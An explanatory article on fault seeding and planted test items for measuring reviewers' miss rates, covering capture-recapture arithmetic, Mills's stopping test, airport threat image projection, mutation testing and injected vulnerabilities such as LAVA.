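# Fault seeding and planted test items for measuring reviewers' miss rates

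## What planted errors measure

Fault seeding measures how many errors a reviewer misses. A tester plants errors in material before the reviewer checks it, keeps a list of them, and then counts how many the reviewer found. The name comes from software engineering, but organizations have also used the method to test airport screeners, forensic laboratories, physicians and scientific journal referees.

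Planted errors supply information missing from a reviewer's log, which lists only the errors the reviewer caught. If a software tester reports three bugs, the program may be nearly clean, or the tester may have missed many others. Scazzero and Longenecker's *The Illusion Of Quality* describes an electronics company whose inspectors judged whether electrical connections were acceptable. An experiment on their accuracy showed that they were passing a high proportion of the connections they should have rejected, so managers who relied on the inspection results would have overestimated the product's quality.

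A tester who plants errors knows the right answer for those errors because they made them. A company could instead have a second, better inspector check everything again, but that costs more, and the second inspector misses things too.

### A small example

Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long technical manual and gives it to a proofreader, who finds 15 of them, a miss rate of 25%. The proofreader also finds 30 errors that the editor did not plant. If the proofreader caught three-quarters of the unplanted errors too, the manual had about 40 of them to begin with, and about 10 are still in it.

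The 25% comes from a direct count, but the estimate of 10 remaining errors holds only if the proofreader finds real errors as readily as planted ones. If the editor planted misspellings, but many of the real errors were wrong figures copied from a table, the proofreader might catch only half of the real errors. The 30 real errors found would then be half of 60, leaving 30 instead of 10. The editor could not detect this from the tally, which would be 15 planted and 30 real errors found in either case.

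In its survey of software testing methods, the National Bureau of Standards, then the US government's measurement agency, stated the condition in statistical terms: the planted and original errors must have the same statistical properties, and both the planting and the testing must be unbiased. This may be hard to achieve. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a study from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, reports a general impression, based on little hard data, that any debugger quickly finds some errors while others are consistently hard to find. If a debugger can find only the easy errors, the estimate covers only those and is too low.

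The 1990 US census count of homeless people shows how large the gap can be. Enumerators went out at night to street sites where cities and local census offices said homeless people gathered. The Census Bureau sponsored independent studies that placed unobtrusive observers at a sample of these sites to see whether the enumerators would count them (*Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method*, 1997). *Counting the Homeless* (Devine and Wright, 1992) reports that enumerators in New Orleans counted 19 of 29 teams of observers, or 65.5%. That was the best result among the five cities studied.

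If the same hit rate applied to the real street population, the census would have found about two-thirds of it. But Devine and Wright's decoy teams saw other people, evidently homeless, whom no enumerator approached or counted. When the researchers interviewed homeless people the next morning, no one who had slept outdoors reported having been counted. This evidence is weaker than the decoy tally, since a person asleep in a doorway may not know they were counted, but it points to a real hit rate below two-thirds, perhaps far below. The decoys were waiting at places on the enumerators' list, while many people sleeping outdoors were presumably somewhere else.

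In *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods*, Hopper, Shinn and colleagues (2008) used decoys in New York only to estimate what share of the visible homeless people the enumerators had missed. Decoys in plain view cannot yield a miss rate for people who are out of sight. The researchers also surveyed people who use homeless services.

### The rates

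A planted item is an error, threat or test case that a tester deliberately adds to the material, knowing the correct answer. A real error is one that was already there. The hit rate is the share of errors in the material that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer doesn't catch. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as errors. Prevalence is the share of all reviewed items that contain an error.

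An imaginary factory gives these terms some numbers. Suppose its inspectors receive 10,000 computer chips, of which 1% are faulty, and that they accept 25% of the faulty chips and reject 2% of the sound ones:

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty chips | 75 (hits) | 25 (misses) |
| 9,900 sound chips | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 |

The factory could truthfully advertise that more than 99.7% of the chips it accepts are sound, even though its inspectors miss a quarter of the faulty ones. That figure is high mainly because faults are rare, and it would stay above 98% if the inspectors accepted every chip without looking. The rarity of faults also lowers the share of rejected chips that are really faulty, which is only 75 out of 273, or 27%. With ten times as many faulty chips and the same two rates, that share would be 81%.

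The factory's customers care about the escape rate, the share of *real* errors that pass review undetected. Testers estimate it from the share of planted errors that reviewers miss. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

A hit rate also needs to be read with a false alarm rate, because a proofreader who marked every sentence in the manual as wrong would catch all 20 planted errors, but the marks would not help anyone find them. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, notes that until the early 1960s, psychologists studying people on watch for rare signals mostly reported the percentage of signals detected. Reece calls that measure incomplete because it ignores false alarms. Researchers then took up a theory that separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones, from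 response bias, meaning how ready the person is to flag an item on given evidence.

In live work, false alarms are harder to count than misses. When a reviewer flags something the tester did not plant, it could be a false alarm or a real error, and someone has to check which. In the manual, the editor has to confirm the 30 unplanted finds before counting them as errors. If 6 turn out to be correct text that the proofreader misread, the estimated number of real errors falls from 40 to 32, and the estimated number remaining falls from 10 to 8.

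### Where the method came from

Krebs (2021) traces the arithmetic to John Graunt, who used it in 1662 to estimate the population of London, and names the Danish fisheries biologist C.G.J. Petersen as the first to apply it in ecology, in 1896. The standard formula bears Petersen's name, though *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines a claim that he never used it. Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the marked animals are probably about a tenth of the population.

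The marks don't have to be physical. *Introduction to the handbook* (2005) describes how the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the population of France by treating newborn children as the marked individuals. In a sample of communities with 2,037,615 inhabitants, Laplace found an average of 71,866 births a year, or 3.53% of the inhabitants. France had about a million births a year, so if the same percentage held nationwide, its population was about 28.3 million.

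Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in 1972 to count the errors in a program this way, with one change. Biologists mark animals that already live in the lake, whereas Mills had the tester add known errors to the program. According to the 1977 Air Force study, M. Hyman proposed a version closer to the biologists' method, in which two people debug the same program independently and the errors that both find take the place of the recaptured animals. Statisticians later studied designs like Mills's for counting people. Laska and Meisner (1993), in *A plant-capture method for estimating the size of a population*, require planted individuals to be "otherwise indistinguishable" from the rest, the same assumption the editor made about the manual.

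Another line of thought began with jobs that involve watching for rare events. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Gerald Weinberg brought the idea to programming in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), under the name "bebugging". His model was the radar operator who spends eight hours watching a screen for an unidentified aircraft that almost never comes. Artificial aircraft kept such operators alert and let the system estimate how well each one was doing. Weinberg thought the same trick might cure programmers of overconfidence, but he conceded that nobody could imitate a bug as well as an aircraft on a radar screen.

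### Three purposes

Mills wanted to estimate how many errors a program contained, while Weinberg wanted to change how programmers worked and to grade them. A design that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another.

To estimate how many errors remain in a piece of work, the tester needs planted errors that match the work's real ones in kind and difficulty. The tester also needs a count of the real errors found, because the estimate scales up from it. It hardly matters who did the reviewing, and the estimate still describes the program if five testers pool their finds.

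To measure reviewers or teams, a tester should give them all the same items, or items of equal difficulty, and enough of them that one unlucky miss does not decide the score. The test should also include sound items, so that the tester can count false alarms. The work need not contain any errors besides the planted ones. Moderately unrealistic items do less harm here than when the aim is to estimate how many errors remain. If the planted errors are all somewhat too easy, everyone's hit rate will be too high, but the better reviewers may still score higher.

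A tester who wants to keep reviewers alert may not need a score. Reece ran an experiment in which people watched a display for occasional signals, a task at which performance normally declines during the session. When Reece held the rate of real signals constant and steadily raised the rate of artificial ones, the decline disappeared. Many such studies use dummy signals that the watcher should not respond to. These can help keep a person attentive, but they can't measure a miss rate because they produce no hits or misses.

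Alertness can also interfere with measurement. Reece describes a 1964 experiment by Wilkinson in which people listened for tones slightly shorter than the rest. Adding artificial signals identical to the real ones improved detection but also increased false alarms, because the extra signals made listeners readier to respond. A miss rate measured while items are being planted may therefore be lower than the rate without them. This does little harm in a program that plants items all the time, since the tested conditions are the working conditions. It matters a good deal when an organization tests for one week a year and reports the result as its normal performance.

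Airport security has used planted test items for several purposes from the start. Its main tool is threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images screeners inspect at work. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to bring it to passenger checkpoints, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and keep a record of their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The Transportation Security Administration, which later took over the checkpoints, listed three uses for the images in TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a page on its website: keeping officers attentive, evaluating them individually and shaping their training. Maguire and Dunn, who wrote a test plan for the aviation agency's checked-baggage version, asked whether the projected threats improve and maintain the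 detection of explosives. They asked separately whether the results can measure individual screeners, which doesn't follow from an improvement in detection, or the reverse.

### Four choices

Whatever the purpose, anyone setting up such a program has to decide what to plant, how often, who may know about it, and what happens when a reviewer misses it.

The main consideration in choosing errors to plant is how closely they resemble naturally occurring ones. The easiest errors to invent are often crude, and a reviewer may catch them far more often than natural errors. A tester who tries to be cunning may instead produce errors harder than any the reviewer would meet at work.

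Planting more items gives a steadier score, because with only 10 items a single miss moves it by ten percentage points. But each item takes up the reviewer's time and makes errors more common. The editor who put 20 errors into a manual with 40 real ones increased the number of errors by half, and reviewers may behave differently when there is more to find.

Tests differ in how much reviewers know about the planted errors. Weinberg's programmer would know that the program contained planted errors, but not where or what they were. New York City's annual street count is similar. The city publicly describes decoys as a quality control measure, and Shadow Count, the project that supplied them in January 2025, openly recruited paid decoys to stand on streets and in subways overnight. A volunteer enumerator could easily learn that decoys were out that night, but not which people they were. A stricter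 test would keep reviewers from knowing that anything had been planted, but this is harder to arrange and may leave them feeling deceived when they find out.

The editor must remove the 5 planted errors that the proofreader missed, or the test will have made the manual worse. The tester can also tell the reviewer about the misses right away, use the results to plan training, or enter them in a personnel file. After Scazzero and Longenecker found that inspectors had passed so many bad connections, they looked for deficiencies in management and recommended changes to the inspection process. If an employer docks pay for each miss, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted items look like, and a reviewer who has learned that can score well on them while missing as many real errors as before.

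## Estimating how many real errors remain

Mills's method scales up from a proportion, like the estimate for the proofread manual. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives a software example in which someone plants 100 faults in a program, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real faults. Since 219 is 73% of 300, the program had about 300 real faults, and about 81 remain.

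In general, let *t* be the number of planted errors, *s* the number of errors the reviewer finds in all, and *c* the number of those finds that were planted. Let *N* be the total number of errors in the material after planting, which is the unknown. Planted errors make up *t*/*N* of everything there is to find and *c*/*s* of everything found. If the reviewer finds both kinds equally easily, the two fractions should be about the same, which gives

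N ≈ st/c

The number of real errors is then N − t. In Cameron's example, s is 292, so N is 292 × 100/73 = 400. Subtracting the 100 planted faults leaves 300 real errors.

### How far luck can move the answer

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, the 1977 Air Force study, shows how unstable the formula is when the numbers are small. Suppose a program has 80 real errors, a tester plants 20 more, and a debugger finds 25 errors in all. A fifth of the errors are planted, so about 5 of the 25 found should be planted, and the formula then gives the correct total of 100. If 4 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives 125, and if 6 are, it gives 83. The estimate of real errors is therefore 105, 80 or 63, depending on whether the debugger finds 4, 5 or 6 planted errors. The estimate can't fall between these values because c, the number of planted errors found, is a whole number.

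To see how often c misses its ideal value, picture an urn with N balls, of which t are red. Someone draws s balls blindfolded and doesn't put any back. The chance that exactly c of them are red follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(c) = (t choose c) × (N − t choose s − c) / (N choose s)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The average value of c is st/N, which is 5 in the study's example, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The debugger would find exactly 5 planted errors in only 23% of such tests, and 4, 5 or 6 in 61%. In the other 39%, the formula would give an estimated total of 167 or more, or 71 or less.

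The same distribution gives a more formal reason for the formula. Take the observed c as fixed and ask which N would make it most probable. Raising the supposed total from N − 1 to N multiplies P(c) by

(N − s)(N − t) / [N(N − s − t + c)]

This factor is greater than 1 when N is below st/c and less than 1 when N is above it, so the probability rises until N reaches st/c and then falls. The value of N at the peak is the maximum likelihood estimate, which here is st/c rounded down.

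Being the most likely value doesn't make it right on average. In the example, one planted error too few adds 25 to the estimate, while one too many takes off only 17. Over many repetitions the estimates would average about 119 instead of 100. (When c is zero the formula breaks down, and the study arbitrarily sets the estimate at 2st.) The study therefore prefers a modified estimate:

N ≈ (s + 1)(t + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

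The modified estimate is always finite, and its average is almost exactly right. Because (t choose c)/(c + 1) equals (t + 1 choose c + 1)/(t + 1), the average of (s + 1)(t + 1)/(c + 1) over all possible values of c is N + 1, less a small amount that depends on the chance of finding no planted errors. Subtracting 1 leaves N, less the same small amount. In the example, the modified estimates average 99.9.

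A single estimate can still be far from the true total. With the correction, counts of 4, 5 and 6 give totals of 108, 90 and 77, so the ideal count no longer gives the true total. The correction somewhat reduces the typical error in the estimate. For a program with 270 errors, 60 of them planted and 60 found, the study puts this typical error at about 60 with the modified formula and about 67 with the simple one. It recommends the modified formula when the total is above about 50. In smaller programs the simple formula has more bias but less scatter, so the choice is a matter of judgment.

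### Confidence limits

Because this estimate is so unsteady, it should be reported with a range, which usually includes every value of N for which the observed c would not be surprising. The Air Force study calculates the range with a normal approximation. When t and s are both 25 and c is 4, the simple estimate is 156 and the modified one is 134, but the 90% interval runs from 88 to 328 and the 50% interval from 121 to 209.

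The bell curve is a rough fit when c is so small. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to get correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both for tests with a fixed sample size and for sequential tests, in which the results determine when to stop. For a fixed number of finds, the hypergeometric distribution gives exact limits directly. The upper 90% limit is the largest N that gives at least a 5% chance of finding as many planted errors as the reviewer did, and the lower limit is the smallest N that gives at least a 5% chance of finding as few.

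For the program with 80 real errors, if the debugger finds exactly the ideal 5 planted ones, those limits are 60 and 230. Subtracting the planted errors, the tester can say the program had between 40 and 210 real errors. The simple estimate was exactly right in this case, but the tester could not have known that.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many planted errors the reviewer can be expected to find, which is st/N. The study gives a planning example. Suppose a manager guesses that a program has 150 errors in all and wants a standard deviation of about 30. That requires st/N to be about 13, so st must be about 2,000, and planting 40 errors and stopping after 50 finds would do. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, passes on stricter advice from two other researchers, Schick and Wolverton: the expected number should be above 20, to keep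 the estimate close to unbiased. The program with 20 planted errors and 25 finds had an expected number of 5. (Tracking one reviewer's miss rate over time raises different questions of sample size, which come later.)

### Mills's stopping test

When the reviewer finds every planted error, c equals t and N equals s, so the formula estimates that no real errors remain. That estimate is far too confident, since a tester could get it by planting one error and waiting for it to turn up. According to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*, Mills dealt with the problem by adding a test of a claim about the program.

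The tester claims that the program has at most k real errors, plants t errors, and keeps testing until all t have turned up. If more than k real errors have turned up by then, the claim is false. If not, the claim survives with a confidence of

t/(t + k + 1)

With 10 planted errors and a claim that the program has no real ones, that is 10/11, or 91%.

The formula follows from the order in which errors turn up. Suppose the program has k + 1 real errors, one more than the claim allows. If all t + k + 1 errors are equally easy to find, every order is equally likely. The test fails to expose the false claim only if at least one real error is still hidden when the last planted one turns up. This means that the last error in the order is a real one, which has probability (k + 1)/(t + k + 1). The test therefore exposes the false claim with probability t/(t + k + 1), and this probability is higher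 if the program has more than k + 1 real errors.

Readers who look up the formula may find it misprinted. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, works an example with a minus sign in front of the number of real errors. The sign doesn't affect the result there because the number is zero. But with 6 planted errors and a claim of at most 3 real ones, the minus sign would give a confidence of 150%. QATestLab works that case with a plus sign and gets 60%, which agrees with the derivation.

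High confidence requires many planted faults. Pfleeger calculates that to be 98% confident a program is fault-free, testers must plant 49 faults and find all of them without finding a real one. For 95% confidence that at most 3 real errors exist, the formula requires 76 planted faults.

The percentage is also only the chance that the test would expose a false claim, although Pfleeger describes it as the likelihood that the software is free of faults. Suppose a company plants 10 errors in each of 100 programs, where 95 of the programs contain one real error and 5 are clean. All 5 clean programs pass, and so do about one in eleven of the others, or roughly 9. Of the 14 programs that pass with "91% confidence", only 5 are clean.

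A more practical difficulty is that the last planted error may take a very long time to find, or never be found. Pfleeger reports that Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, suggested a version that doesn't require finding every planted error. If the tester stops after finding 9 of 10 planted errors and no real ones, confidence in a claim that there are no real errors is 82%, rather than the 91% from finding all 10. This is because a single real error would already have been found in 9 of its 11 possible places in the order of discovery.

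### When the assumptions fail

All of this arithmetic treats the reviewer as someone drawing balls blindfolded. It assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find, that finding one doesn't help with finding another, that errors don't interfere with each other, and that the tester identifies every find correctly. The direction of the bias depends on how these assumptions fail:

| What happens | Estimate of real errors |
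|---|---|
| Planted errors are easier to find than real ones | Too low |
| Planted errors are harder to find than real ones | Too high |
| The reviewer recognizes the planter's style after a few finds | Too low |
| One real error leads the reviewer to others like it | Too high |
| A planted error crashes the program before it reaches a real one | Too low |
| A real error hides a planted one | Too high |
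| A repair creates a new error, which the reviewer then finds | Too high |
| The tester counts a false alarm, or one error twice, as real finds | Too high |
| The tester mistakes a planted error for a real one | Too high |
| The tester mistakes a real error for a planted one | Too low |

Some of these depend on good record-keeping. If the manual's editor had counted one of the planted errors the proofreader found as a real one, the estimate would have been 44 real errors instead of 40. A careful list of the planted errors and their locations prevents this mistake.

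Differences in difficulty are much harder to deal with. Suppose a document has 100 real errors, and the reviewer catches 90% of the easy half, such as misspellings, and 10% of the hard half, such as wrong figures. The tester plants 20 errors, all easy. On average the reviewer finds 18 of these, along with 45 easy real errors and 5 hard ones. The estimated total is 20 × 50/18, or about 56 real errors. Subtracting the 50 already found leaves about 6, but 50 actually remain, 45 of them hard.

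Increasing the number of easy planted errors to 200 would leave the estimate at about 56 but make the confidence interval much narrower, so the tester would be more confident in a wrong answer. The stopping test would also go wrong, since a hard error will usually still be hidden when the tester finds the last easy planted one.

The estimate can also be too high if planted faults are harder to detect than real ones, as hand-planted faults seemed to be in Andrews (2005). Farr says the assumption that both kinds are equally hard to find is impossible to check, especially late in development, when testers have removed the easy errors, such as misspelled output, and only very subtle ones are left.

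Errors can vary in difficulty, though, as long as the planted ones have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. If the tester had planted 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones, the reviewer would have found about 9 of the easy ones and 1 of the hard ones. The estimate would then be 20 × 50/10 = 100, which is correct.

The Air Force study's remedy builds on this by sorting errors into classes of difficulty. In one of its examples, a program contains 2,000 errors, of which 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The tester has planted 100 of these in the same proportions. The debugger finds 580 errors, none of them hard. If 29 of the finds are planted, the formula gives 580 × 100/29 = 2,000. This is correct because the 10 hard planted errors also went unfound, which lowered the hit rate by the right amount. If by chance only 26 of the finds were planted, the estimate would be 2,231.

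A tester who doesn't know the mix can apply the formula to each class separately, but then the reviewer has to find enough planted errors in every class. In the document with 100 errors, the estimate for the hard half would depend on 10 planted errors, of which the reviewer would find one on average and none about a third of the time. To expect 20 finds, in line with the advice Farr passes on, the tester would have to plant 200 hard errors in a document that has only 50 real hard ones.

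Knowing the mix is also hard, because it requires knowing what the undiscovered errors are like. Pfleeger suggests basing the planted faults on records from similar past projects, but warns that this helps only organizations that have such projects, and that systems that seem similar may differ in unexpected ways. Past records also contain only the errors that somebody eventually found. The study's scheme also assumes that people can judge an error's difficulty on sight, but a debugger who has just found an error may well underestimate how hard it was to find.

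### Two reviewers and no planted errors

Hyman's version of the method uses two independent reviewers, so the tester does not have to imitate real errors. If the reviewers find x and y errors, with q in common, the total is about xy/q. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, including 15 that the first group also found. The first group caught half of the second group's faults, which suggests that it catches half of all faults. Its 25 finds are then half of about 50. Together the groups have found 40 different faults, so about 10 remain.

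The sources disagree about the cost of using two testing teams. Farr thinks few organizations can afford it, particularly because projects that fall behind schedule make up time by shortening testing. The Air Force study considers the expense small if the program needs thorough debugging anyway, because the only wasted effort is finding the same errors twice. In Pfleeger's example, that is 15 of 55 finds. The study's view seems reasonable for work that would get a second review in any case, since nobody has to plant errors or remove them.

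Farr also writes that using two teams avoids the problem of matching planted errors to real ones. This is true, but differences in difficulty can still make the estimate too low. If two reviewers of the same 100-error document each catch 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, each finds about 50 errors, and about 41 of these are the same, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 50 × 50/41, or about 61 errors. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so the estimate is that 2 remain, when the true number is 41.

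If the reviewers have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose one catches 90% of the misspellings and 10% of the wrong figures, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 50 errors, but they have only about 9 in common, so the formula gives a total of 278. The Air Force study compares such reviewers to people "fishing in different waters". They are a good pair to hire, since together they find 91 of the 100 errors, but their overlap is a poor guide to how many are left. If reviewers share notes, the extra overlap makes the estimate too low.

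Using more reviewers reduces the effect of luck. With three reviewers, the study suggests averaging the overlaps of the three pairs before applying the formula. In its example, each reviewer finds 25 errors and the pairs overlap by 4, 11 and 6. The average overlap is 7, which gives a 90% interval of 70 to 120, compared with 62 to 148 for a single overlap of 7. The gain is probably smaller than this, because each reviewer belongs to two pairs and so the pairs aren't independent. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the pairs share.

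With several reviewers, however, a tester can also use the number of errors that only one or two of them caught. If many errors were each caught by only one reviewer, there are probably many more that nobody caught. Chao (1987) developed an estimate for animals that are not equally easy to catch, which works well when most of those caught turn up only once or twice. The estimate is the number of different animals caught plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number caught exactly once and f₂ the number caught exactly twice. Suppose four reviewers read the document with 100 errors, and each catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half. On average they would find 67 different errors, with about 15 caught by one reviewer and 5 by two. Chao's formula adds about 22, for a total near 90. That is still too low, but much closer than the estimate of 61 from two reviewers.

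*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same reasoning to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It uses the behaviors a fuzzer has triggered only once or twice to estimate how many it has not yet triggered, and how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. Böhme tried the estimates on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found reasonably low bias and high precision.

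Such methods depend on somebody catching at least a few of the difficult errors. If none of the four reviewers checks the sums in a table, no wrong total will appear among the errors caught once or twice, and the estimate will leave out all such errors. Planting ten wrong totals in the tables would reveal the gap, because the reviewers would miss all ten.

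## Making planted errors that resemble real ones

Wrong totals in a table are easy to plant, but most errors are harder to imitate. A planted error can resemble a real one by looking like it on the page, causing the same failures in use, or being equally hard to find. Testers need the last resemblance most, because the escape rate depends on how hard errors are to find. An artificial look matters mainly because it can reveal that an item was planted, as bad blending would for a weapon inserted into an X-ray image.

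Much of the research on this question comes from software, where the "reviewer" is often a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Because these checks don't involve reading the code, a fault that most tests miss may be obvious to someone reading the program, and vice versa.

### Faults written by hand

One method is to ask experienced people to invent faults, as researchers did for the widely used Siemens suite. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) reports that ten people wrote faults for the suite's seven small programs, mostly without knowing of each other's work, and tried to make them as realistic as possible. The suite's creators then ran a large pool of tests on the faulty programs. They discarded about 38% of the faults because 350 or more tests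 caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect.

People can invent faults that no mechanical rule would produce, such as one caused by misreading a requirement. But a set of invented faults reflects its inventors' idea of a typical fault, and they may be poor judges of how hard their own faults are to find. In the Siemens suite, discarding many easy faults also changed the mix of faults.

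### Faults made by rule

A mutation tool goes through a program line by line and, wherever one of its rules applies, makes a copy with just that change. Each copy is called a mutant. Andrews and colleagues used rules that replace a whole number with a different one, swap an operator for another of the same class (such as a minus for a plus), reverse the condition in an "if" or "while" statement, or delete a statement. They got more than 11,000 working mutants from one program of about 5,900 lines, and anyone else can get the same set by applying the same rules.

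Many mutants are useless as test items. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives examples from a program that converts line endings in text files. One mutant doesn't compile. Another sets a starting value to 1,000 instead of 0 and fails on every input. A subtler mutant changes a line that stops the program when the number of characters in its buffer is *at least* a certain limit, so that it stops when the number *equals* the limit. Since the number rises by one at a time, the two versions always behave identically.

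An equivalent mutant is a change to a program's code that doesn't affect its behavior. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants. They are a nuisance for software testers and a worse problem for anyone scoring reviewers, because a reviewer who correctly passes one would be recorded as missing an error.

The case for mutants depends on two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a faulty program differs from a correct one by only a small change in the text. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests good enough to catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. If both are true, mutants are useful for judging tests, but they may still not be as hard for a person to spot as real faults.

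### Comparing planted faults with real ones

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind fault seeding on 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job. They made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error, and measured difficulty by the average time until a version failed. A summary of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that both planted errors and the programs' own errors could be arbitrarily hard to locate, and counts this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard. That seems generous, because two sets of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still have very different shares of hard ones.

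The other results were worse for seeding. Errors of the same type differed in difficulty, so a tester can't match difficulty just by matching types. Planted errors also occasionally corrected real ones, as could happen if a tester changed a line to add one to a count that was already one too low.

Andrews and colleagues compared mutants with both real and hand-written faults. The real ones were 38 faults that programmers had fixed in Space, a program from the European Space Agency. The hand-written ones were those of the Siemens suite. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and calculated the average share of faults that a suite caught:

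| | Mutants caught | Other faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Space (real faults) | 75% | 77% |
| Seven Siemens programs (hand-written faults) | 90–99% | 63–93% |

So the mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults, while the detection rate for hand-written faults was on average 22 percentage points lower than for mutants. But no program had both real and hand-written faults, and Space is more than ten times as long as any of the others. Discarding the easy faults probably widened the gap too. The result is a good reason to doubt that the Siemens faults are typical, but a weaker reason to distrust hand-written faults in general.

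In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used far more real faults. They studied 357 from five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For each real fault they took a test suite that missed it, added a test that caught it, and checked whether the larger suite also caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. The researchers examined the other 95 by hand. Stronger or additional rules could have imitated 32 of them, such as a line that looked for the first dot in a name when it should have looked for the last. The researchers could see no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

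Even the 73% figure shows only a modest resemblance. When the added test ran no code that the earlier tests had skipped, it caught only two more mutants on average, so only a few of the 230,000 mutants behave somewhat like any given real fault.

### Looking alike and behaving alike

Some newer tools try to make planted faults look more natural. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Vs. Semantic similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, checked whether such faults also behave more like real ones. They compared four tools:

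- PiTest applies simple mutation rules.
- IBIR reads a bug report, finds the parts of the program it probably concerns, and applies common repairs there in reverse.
- DeepMutation uses a neural network that learned to undo repairs from about 787,000 bug-fixing changes.
- A tool built on CodeBERT, a language model for code, hides one word or symbol at a time and fills the gap with the model's guesses.

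To measure likeness in form, the researchers used a score from machine translation that counts the short sequences two texts share. For behavior, they compared the set *F* of tests that fail on the real fault with the set *G* that fail on the planted one:

similarity = |F ∩ G| / √(|F| × |G|)

If 4 tests fail on the real fault and 9 on the planted one, with 3 in common, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. The similarity is 1 when the same tests fail for both faults.

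How closely a planted fault looked like a real one had no visible relationship to how closely it behaved like one. Some that looked almost identical to real faults behaved the same way, and others behaved completely differently. CodeBERT produced at least one behavioral match for 60% of the real faults, PiTest for 47%, IBIR for 43% and DeepMutation for 7%. These figures partly reflect volume, since PiTest generated 1.1 million faults and DeepMutation about 3,000. With every tool, fewer than 5% of the planted faults matched on average, so a tester who picks one at random will usually get one that behaves differently from the real fault.

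Errors that produce identical behavior aren't necessarily equally hard for a reader to find, either. In one of the study's examples, a programmer had left out a check for a missing value. A simple mutant replaced that check in the correct code with "true", so the program always went ahead. The two versions behave the same way, but a reader could easily overlook an absent check and would probably notice a condition that can never be false.

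### Putting old faults back

A tester can avoid imitation by restoring a fault that somebody has already fixed. Just and colleagues got their 357 real faults this way. They searched the programs' histories for changes marked as bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. For 836 of these, they could compile the versions before and after the fix. Of those, 437 had a test that failed because of the fault before the fix and passed after it. Finally, they removed unrelated edits from each fix and discarded the cases where they couldn't separate those edits from the fix. Reversing the cleaned-up fix restores the original fault.

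These faults are real, but they are a selected sample, because somebody noticed each one, thought it worth fixing and left enough evidence to reproduce it. *PROBE* (2026) shows how much such a sample can leave out. It sorts the bugs found by AI coding agents and by human maintainers into 33 types. The maintainers were more likely to fix visible failures and conflicts between a program's behavior and its description, while the agents more often found subtle logical errors. A panel of AI models judged about 85% of the agents' findings valid, and *PROBE* estimates that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid ones would stay unfixed for at least a decade.

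If reviewers also tend to miss subtle errors, a set made from old fixes will underestimate the escape rate. Another risk is that a reviewer remembers the fix, or that an AI reviewer saw it in training. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes FixReverter, a tool that reduces this risk by learning patterns from past fixes and applying them at new places in the code. The resulting faults are new, but they are again artificial.

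### Injected vulnerabilities

Researchers who test security tools want faults that an attacker could exploit, along with an input that proves each one works. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) built *LAVA*, a system that produces both automatically. It runs a program on an ordinary file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses, because an attacker could change them without changing the path the program takes. Then it finds a later point in the run where the program does something risky, such as copying a block of memory.

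The system adds code that carries the unused bytes to that point and corrupts the copying if the bytes have a certain value. It then compiles the program and runs it on an altered file to confirm that the fault causes a crash. The researchers tried 2,000 candidates in each of four programs, and between 10% and 53% worked, depending on the program.

The inserted code is conspicuous. It calls functions named "lava_set" and "lava_get", and one fault triggers when the first four bytes of a file spell "lava". A human reviewer who noticed one such fault could find the rest with a text search. The researchers did assess realism, but they measured where in a program's run the faults occurred and how much of the normal data flow they preserved.

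They could also adjust how hard a fault was to find, at least for a fuzzer. Given five hours per fault, a fuzzer found none of the 12 faults triggered only by one exact four-byte value, but 11 of the 14 triggered by any of about two million values. The two kinds would look much the same to a person reading the code.

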